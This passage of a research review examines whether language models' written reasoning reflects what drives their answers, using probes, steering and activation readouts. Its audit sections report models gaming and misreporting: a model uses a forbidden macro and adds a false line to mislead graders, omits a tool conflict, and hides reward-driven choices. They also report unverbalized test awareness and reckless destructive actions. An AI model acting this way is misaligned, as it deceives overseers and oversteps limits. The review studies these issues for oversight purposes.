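In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers, so the models could usually produce the same answer without it. Early probes can fail to detect this. For Qwen 2.5 3B on logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers, although the probe's AUROC was only 0.69.

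But most of the answers about anachronisms changed when the reasoning supported the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues conclude that the model forms an answer early and that contrary reasoning can still override it. A model that follows reversed reasoning is evidently using the text, so its original reasoning may have helped keep the answer in place, even though the model could have reached that answer without it. The answers about social acceptability were less sensitive to reversal, so the reasoning given for them is more likely to have had no effect.

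### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote. They used questions the model had answered correctly and tried to steer it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they also added random vectors of the same size.

Steering along $w$ changed more answers than random steering for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, whose answers changed less often under random steering. In many cases, strong random steering changed about half the answers, as expected if it reduced the model to guessing between "yes" and "no".

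Steering also changed the reasoning. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer steering pushed it towards. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, although nobody has shown that the model lacked a truer account. Another steered model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. They call this non-entailment, because the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

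They consider two other explanations for the changed answers. One is that steering damages the model's ability to reason. They reply that random steering was less effective and that the false premises were well chosen to support the new answer. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses, a language model judge found well-supported wrong answers in only 47. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and in 108 the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow. Damage may therefore explain many of the steered responses, though probably not the coherent ones.

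The other explanation is that steering changes what the model writes, and the text then produces the answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in the non-entailment cases the answer changed even though the text still supported the old one. But they acknowledge that the steering continued while the model was writing its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no".

The Messi example fits the second explanation fairly well. When Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to $w$, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. If steering towards "plausible" made the model represent Messi as a basketball player, that representation could have produced the answer. The reasoning would then describe a real cause of the answer, even though the researchers had induced that cause.

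### From steered reasoning to ordinary reasoning

Steering shows that these models can write false premises to support an imposed answer, but not how often they do so without steering. The imposed answer in these experiments was always wrong, so true premises rarely supported it. A model that settles early on the *correct* answer can defend it with true premises, as the unsteered model did in the Messi example.

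Steering also pushes the model in the same direction at every token, whereas an ordinary early answer can fade or change as the model writes. A closer test would use unsteered runs and compare the mistakes that the early probe had predicted with those it had not. If the judge found false premises in most of the predicted mistakes but few of the others, that would be evidence that early answers lead to invented reasons without steering.

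The results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. In one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models rely more on what they write.

### Early answers to easy questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answers of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems. At successive points in the reasoning they predicted the final answer in three ways:

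- A probe read the activations of all the tokens written so far.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the answer it indicated, or replied that it could not yet tell.

The probe computes its scores for the four options as

$$z = \sum_t a_t W_v h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $W_v$ turns it into four scores, and $a_t$ is a learned weight that determines how much that token counts. According to Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the paper from the company where most of the researchers work, the best such probes reached 87.98% accuracy on MMLU. Simple probes on single tokens did not exceed 31.85%, where guessing would give 25%. A researcher who had tried only the simple kind might have concluded that the model had no early answer.

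On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were quite accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. Goodfire adds that the word does not imply deception.

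To measure the difference between the datasets, they compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on. The difference in rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Because the measure compares rates, it would be zero for a probe that was always 20 points ahead of the monitor. The low figure for GPQA therefore means that the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate, but the probe may still have found information that was missing from the text.

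The gap on MMLU could also arise from honest reasoning. The monitor reports an answer only once the text indicates one, so it would lag when the reasoning compares four options before choosing, even if the comparison affected the choice.

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all the options three times, while the probe's predicted answer stayed the same. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in these responses, compared with 0.045 in the others. In a response to a question about Python, the model noted a difference between Python versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction both changed. But across all responses, reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking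 did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

Goodfire reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. The lost accuracy may come partly from errors by the probe, whose prediction replaced the model's answer. Later reasoning may also have occasionally corrected a confident early answer.

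### Matching internal commitment to the text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written answers step by step in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step $t$ they used the logit lens to get the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed when $p_t$ was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their measure is the share of steps at which the two agree:

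$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{steps where both or neither indicate the answer}}{\text{all steps}}$$

Suppose a response has ten steps, the lens indicates the answer from step 3, and the text states it from step 8. The two agree at steps 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, so the agreement is 50%. Across the models and seven sets of questions, agreement averaged 61.9%. It depended heavily on the task, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% for individual combinations of model and question set.

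The text can mention the correct answer while the lens gives it a low probability, so a disagreement between them does not always mean that the model settled its answer before the text revealed it. In one mathematics problem, the text derived a lower bound of 16 at a step where the lens gave the correct answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, when the text stated that the minimum was 16.

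Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the disagreements as "confabulated steps", in which the model supposedly keeps writing after settling its answer. Their criterion requires only that the lens and the text disagree and that $p_t$ changes by less than 0.02, so a step where $p_t$ stays near zero could also qualify. They report that an estimated 85.4% of these steps occur in responses where commitment did not come at least two steps before the text gave the answer. Such a response has room for about one step between commitment and statement, unless the text never states the correct answer. Many of these steps were therefore probably not written after the model had settled its answer.

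They counted roughly 100,000 steps and checked only 1,704 of them more closely, finding high, stable probabilities. The 61.9% figure is good evidence that the answer often appears at different times in the lens and in the text, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning did not contribute to the answer. In the 35 combinations for which they measured it, reasoning raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 68.6%.

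### Early answers that are not settled

An answer that a probe can predict may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of commitment. Let $A_j$ be 1 if the model answers correctly when interrupted at point $j$, and 0 otherwise. The commitment point is

$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}$$

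If the model is right at points 0 and 1, wrong at 2 and 3, and right from 4 onwards, it commits at point 4. By this definition, the model mostly committed near the end of its reasoning, even though it often gave the right answer when interrupted at the prompt, which means the information was available before the answer was stable.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that models typically commit to an answer before it is readable in the text. The study counts a model as committed once its preference for the eventual answer passes a threshold, so this does not contradict the other result. Some of the delay arose because the instructions required the model to fill in several lines of a template before giving its verdict, not because it was hiding its answer.

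A model's early answer may stay the same even when its written reasoning is a real check on that answer. Suppose the traffic-light model leans towards "green" at the prompt, then writes about each lamp and keeps its answer. If it would have switched to "red" after writing that the upper lamp was lit, the check mattered. The probe would make the same prediction for a model that ignored what it wrote about the lamps.

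Reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still give the true grounds for it. A mathematician who already knows that a theorem is true can write a valid proof, and the proof may contain the argument that first convinced her. Likewise, a model reading a sentence about Iwo Jima might compute while processing the prompt that iPhones did not exist in 1945, decide that the sentence contains an anachronism, and then write that explanation. The written explanation came too late to cause the answer, but the reason it gives did cause it. Claim 4, that the stated reasons did not bring about the answer, is then false, and the explanation is faithful.

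### Probes that read back the text

A probe applied after the reasoning has a different problem, because by then the activations also contain information about what the model has written. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) examines this in a task where Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent.

Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe was no better a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but at the end its AUROC was 0.976. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, a probe at the prompt reached 0.997.

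Mendi and Bent infer that the reasoning model forms its decision late in its chain of thought. That may be right, but probe performance could also jump at the end because the probe detects a conclusion already written in the reasoning, such as a sentence that the assistant should stay quiet. Their text classifier received only the conversation, so a fairer control for the last probe would be a classifier that also receives the reasoning.

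The same paper identifies this problem in a related experiment on *reasons*. The data labelled each conversation with a type of reason for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. In 89 responses, the model stated a different type of reason from the label. A probe applied after the reasoning matched the stated type in 40.4% of these cases and the label in 20.2%. Before the reasoning, it matched the stated type in 25.8% and the label in 34.8%. Someone who had only the later result might have concluded that the model was honestly reporting an internal reason, when the probe may have been detecting the reason the model had already written.

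These figures are rough because two people who sorted the stated reasons into types agreed on only 38.3% of them. The timing problem affects accusations of rationalization as well as defences against them, because a probe applied at the end of the reasoning, including researchers' probes for hints, can't show that the answer was fixed beforehand.

### A test for idle reasoning

Reasoning is *idle* if removing or altering it leaves the answer unchanged, but altering the model's early state changes the answer. The second condition is needed because a model that gives the same answer without the reasoning might be computing it from the question alone, and only when it writes the answer.

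Cutting a model's reasoning can give misleading results, because it also disrupts the format the model is used to. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of decisions changed. When they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Without reasoning, this model decides to speak almost every time, so disrupting the format alone can change its decision. The fair comparison is between real reasoning and filler, and the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more decisions than the filler did.

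Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point after which further reasoning no longer affects the answer. They cut responses off after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. They kept only responses in which reasoning had made a clear difference. Confidence often jumped at a single sentence. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b.

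In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems, they then changed some of the numbers by up to 5:

| Share of numbers changed | Answers preserved, changes before the jump | Answers preserved, changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The reasoning before the jump clearly influenced the answer. It also included confident guesses at other answers, which the model later dropped. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the jump has little or no influence, which fits the first row better than the second. When they changed half the later numbers, 28% of answers changed too. The comparison is also uneven, because they deleted the later text when they altered the earlier part but kept the earlier text when they altered the later part.

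Altering one step at a time is a weak test of whether the reasoning affects the answer. Li and colleagues replaced the text of single "confabulated" steps with text from other responses, and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. But doing the same to random steps lowered it by only 2.1 points. Reasoning often contains repetition, so a model can lose almost any one step and recover the missing information from the rest. To show that the reasoning as a whole did not affect the answer, a researcher has to alter everything in it that supports the answer.

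The second part of the test requires changing the early state while keeping the written reasoning fixed. Cox and colleagues steered the model throughout the response and let the text change, so their experiment does not meet this requirement. A researcher could instead replace the activations at the final colon with those from a question with the opposite answer, supply the original reasoning word for word, and see which answer the model gives. The supplied text should not name the answer, because the model could copy it.

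If the reasoning turns out to be idle, the researcher still has to test the reason it states. In the Iwo Jima example, this means replacing the iPhone with a field radio:

| Change | Idle text that states the true reason | Idle text that states a false reason | Text that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the written reasoning | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Reverse the early state, keep the text | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer stays |
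| Replace the iPhone and let the model answer again | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer changes |

Only the middle column supports calling the explanation a rationalization. If the model still finds an anachronism in the sentence about the radio, something other than the iPhone probably decided its first answer, and the researcher can start looking for it.

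## Readouts in plain language and the model's own reports

Probes and patches test a cause the researcher already suspects. If a model still finds an anachronism after someone replaces the iPhone with a field radio, these methods don't suggest what else decided the answer. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that might suggest other causes, because it turns activations into ordinary sentences without needing a specific question. A researcher can also ask the model about its own states, but it is unclear how much its replies depend on those states.

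### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. For each activation, the procedure is:

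1. The model under study processes a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with $h$ inserted where the vector for one token would normally go. It writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one $h$ came from, processes $z$. A learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$, written $R(z)$.
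4. The training program measures how far the estimate is from the original:

$$\text{error} = \|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

Without preparation, the copies of the model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where a text breaks off. After this stage, the rebuilt activations typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation among activations, and full training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Always guessing the average activation would account for none of it.

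### Why a readout can be false

The error measures only whether the text leads back to the activation. Nothing in the training checks whether each sentence of the text, or *readout*, is true. Suppose an activation is $(3, 1)$, where the first number represents a red traffic light and the second a wet street. Here are two invented readouts:

| Readout | Rebuilt activation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A red traffic light | (2.5, 0) | 1.25 |
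| A red traffic light on a wet street in Lisbon | (2.9, 0.8) | 0.05 |

Training favours the second readout even if the photograph was taken in Oslo. The word "Lisbon" may not affect the reconstruction error, or may reduce it if the reconstructor associates Lisbon with wet streets.

Real readouts contain many such details. One described a couplet about a rabbit as if the words "Wearing my white jacket" were in the prompt, though they were not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from readouts and compare them with the original texts. The verbalizers made false claims at a rate the researchers call substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction improved.

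Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. For example, one readout for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the readouts of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given readout were false.

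The researchers could run these checks only on claims about the input text. If a readout for the traffic-light model mentioned a red light and a wish to please the user, anyone could check the light against the photograph, but nobody could check the wish, which is the evidence needed to call the explanation a rationalization. The verbalizer's early training examples described what a model was supposedly thinking, so such statements sound natural. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the verbalizer is a full language model and could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain.

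### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these readouts to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One safety test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But a readout contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

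Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often readouts showed awareness of a test. The researchers took readouts at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if a language model judged that at least one readout did. Two researchers checked 186 of these judgments and agreed with 97%. The method found awareness in 16% of runs of a test of destructive actions in coding, though the model never expressed it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

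The percentages depend heavily on the number of readouts. If each readout had an independent 0.35% chance of mentioning a test, 50 of them would produce at least one mention in 16% of responses:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0035)^{50} \approx 0.16$$

Comparisons between settings are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three:

- **Tests against real use.** The readouts showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.
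- **More realistic prompts.** When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look like ordinary requests, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. Several of the differences were within the range of chance.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from activations on prompts that did or did not tell the model it was being tested. Adding this direction increased the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced the awareness.

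A verbalizer that inferred "this is a benchmark" from the format of a question would pass the first two checks, because the test prompts also differ from real ones in format. Steering is better evidence because the researchers added or subtracted a direction that did not come from the verbalizer, and they kept the prompt the same. The readouts evidently respond to something inside the model that is related to being tested.

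Together, the checks make a good case for claim 1, that the information was inside the model. But they measure what appears in the readouts, not whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real. Establishing claim 2, that something unmentioned caused the answer, would also require showing that suppressing the suspicion changes Claude's decision about blackmail. Without that evidence, we don't know whether the reasoning hides a cause by leaving out the suspicion, as claim 3 requires.

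### Readouts that point to a cause

In another case from the audit, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The readouts suggested Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Deception appeared in the readouts only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

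They checked the account with an attribution graph, the method used earlier to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from the model's own calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool. This supports claims 2 and 3, since Claude's calculation produced the answer and the reply left that out. Because the graph estimates influence from gradients, patching the precomputed result would strengthen the case.

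Researchers can also use readouts to intervene. They edit a readout $z$ to get $z'$, rebuild an activation from each, and steer with the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$$

In one experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number, and this comparison alone supports claim 2. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in readouts from the end of the formula and used the edit to steer the model. Claude gave odd numbers more often, and steering with random vectors had less effect. This adds evidence that the formula influenced the answer through Claude's internal representation of the reward. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and apparently could not be reproduced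 through Anthropic's public service.

The case closest to a lie came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added the false line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The readouts described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. If they are right, the model aimed to mislead, as models in studies of instructed lying are told to do. However, the readouts are the only evidence of that aim, and nobody has been able to check this kind of statement about a model's purposes.

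A test on a model with a known motive gives some idea of how often readouts reveal one. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to conceal that it did so. An AI agent that used readouts but had no access to the training data discovered this motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without readouts, it succeeded in less than 3%.

### How system cards use internal readouts

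Anthropic now includes internal evidence in its *system cards*, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic writes that its analyses of the model's internals indicate awareness that these actions were transgressive.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a more detailed measure, which cheema (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of the audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

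This is meant to go beyond claim 1, because the definition requires that awareness "shape a substantive choice". But a readout that connects awareness to a choice doesn't show that the awareness caused the choice. jaisood likewise says in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that a readout can put an influence into words without indicating whether it changed the outcome. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic could estimate this by suppressing the awareness in the 43% of transcripts and counting how many choices change.

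### Asking the model about its own states

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking the model afterwards whether it had thought it was being tested, though asking would be easier. The model can reread the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn at the time, and it might not answer honestly. Both problems also arise when the model is asked to explain an answer.

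To test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states, a researcher needs to know what those states contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted known content into them. In the main experiment, Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and named the concept. The prompt did not mention the concept, so the model could not find the answer by rereading the conversation.

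*Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the experiment in open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. VentureBeat reported that models often missed weak injections and became consumed by the concept when the injection was strong. Some versions trained only to be helpful often claimed to notice an injection when there was none. In the same article, Lindsey said the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" because Claude had never encountered such a task in training, and he warned against believing everything a model says about itself. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that training can produce part of the ability, even in a model with 7 billion parameters.

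Naming the injected concept is weak evidence by itself, because steering a model towards oceans makes it more likely to write about oceans whatever the question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises a similar problem with answering "yes" when asked about an injection: the injection might make the model more inclined to say yes to anything. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. But a false positive is a "yes" in a run without an injection, so their result doesn't show how an injection affects answers to unrelated questions. A suitable control would inject "oceans" and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is no.

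In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can produce much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. The companies with the most promising models don't give outsiders access to the models' activations, so Shiller thinks those companies have to show that their models are different.

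Even a model that detected every injection might explain its answers badly. Reporting that "oceans" is present, like reporting that the activations contain "red", only identifies what is there, whereas explaining an answer requires identifying what produced it. Nisbett and Wilson's students had much the same difficulty, because they remembered the word pairs but didn't recognise how the pairs influenced their answers.

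### Separate directions for saying and doing

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared what models report about themselves with what they do. They had four open models fill in questionnaires about their attitude to risk and, in separate conversations, perform tasks that involved taking risks. They steered each model in the same direction and with the same strength for both the questionnaires and the tasks.

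They built the directions in nine ways. Some came from descriptions of a risk-taking or other personality, some from the model's own choices in the tasks, and some from instructions for a specific task. The table shows the number of combinations of method, model and test in which steering with these directions had more effect than steering with random ones.

| Source of the direction | Questionnaires | Risk-taking tasks |
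|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a personality | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | No effect beyond chance | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions for the task | Weak effect | Weak effect |

A model steered to describe itself as a risk-taker did not take more risks. The instructions seemed to affect both its self-description and its behaviour, but much of their effect on behaviour came from superficial cues, mostly words about quantity. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues, the instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while directions based on the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

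The directions that changed self-report were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour. For example, if two directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 have $u \cdot v = 0.05$, moving an activation by 10 along $u$ moves it by 0.5 along $v$. The researchers could therefore combine one direction of each kind to control both self-report and behaviour. Combinations meant to make the two agree did so in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction made them disagree in 77.4% of cases, up from 8.5%, so a model could report caution while taking more risks.

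These results weaken the argument that a self-report must be informative because it usually matches behaviour. Two separate mechanisms could agree by coincidence or because training shaped both. But a questionnaire is about a general tendency, while an explanation is about one answer. As with other steering results, these directions also may not determine self-report and behaviour in ordinary use.

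### The talker and the doer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues more generally in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026) that the part of a current model that talks to the user, promises to obey and apologises for failing does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He bases this on his own use of two models from the summer of 2026, Fable 5 and Sol 5.6, and says that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fits this pattern.

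Yudkowsky's analogy is Schulenburg, the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who passed on Berlin's reassurances to the Soviet government and probably believed them. Schulenburg learned of the German invasion only hours before it began, and then had to read out a list of pretexts that others had written. Yudkowsky argues that it would have been a mistake to think this friendly official controlled Germany or even knew what it was going to do.

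If models work this way, a false explanation is closer to confabulation than to a lie. The part of the model that writes "the lower lamp is lit" would be like the ambassador, producing a plausible account without access to what decided the answer. This would not be confabulation in the strict sense if the true account existed elsewhere in the model, as Berlin's plans existed even though Schulenburg hadn't seen them. A probe might then find the true cause even though that information never reached the process that wrote the explanation, so finding it would not be evidence of a lie.

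The risk-taking study fits this picture because it found that researchers can steer what a model says about itself without changing what it does. The strongest objection is that self-reports and behavior are not always separate. Some of the successful reports in Lindsey's experiments may depend on the internal state they describe, though Shiller's review makes that uncertain. Scalena and colleagues altered the early reasoning of gpt-oss-20b and showed that written text can also control later output. Yudkowsky could reply that this reasoning is part of doing the task, not talking to the user. That reply works less well for Claude Mythos Preview's script, where the macro and the false statement about it belonged to the same piece of work and the readouts connected them.

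Lindsey's method could provide a more direct test. A researcher could inject a vector that makes the traffic-light model answer "green", stop the injection, and ask the model to explain its answer. In a second run, the researcher would write "green" into the reply without injecting anything and ask the same question. The visible conversation is identical in both runs, but the injected state caused the answer only in the first. If the explanations don't differ systematically over many such pairs, the part of the model that produces them has no useful access to that cause, so its false explanations can't be lies about it.
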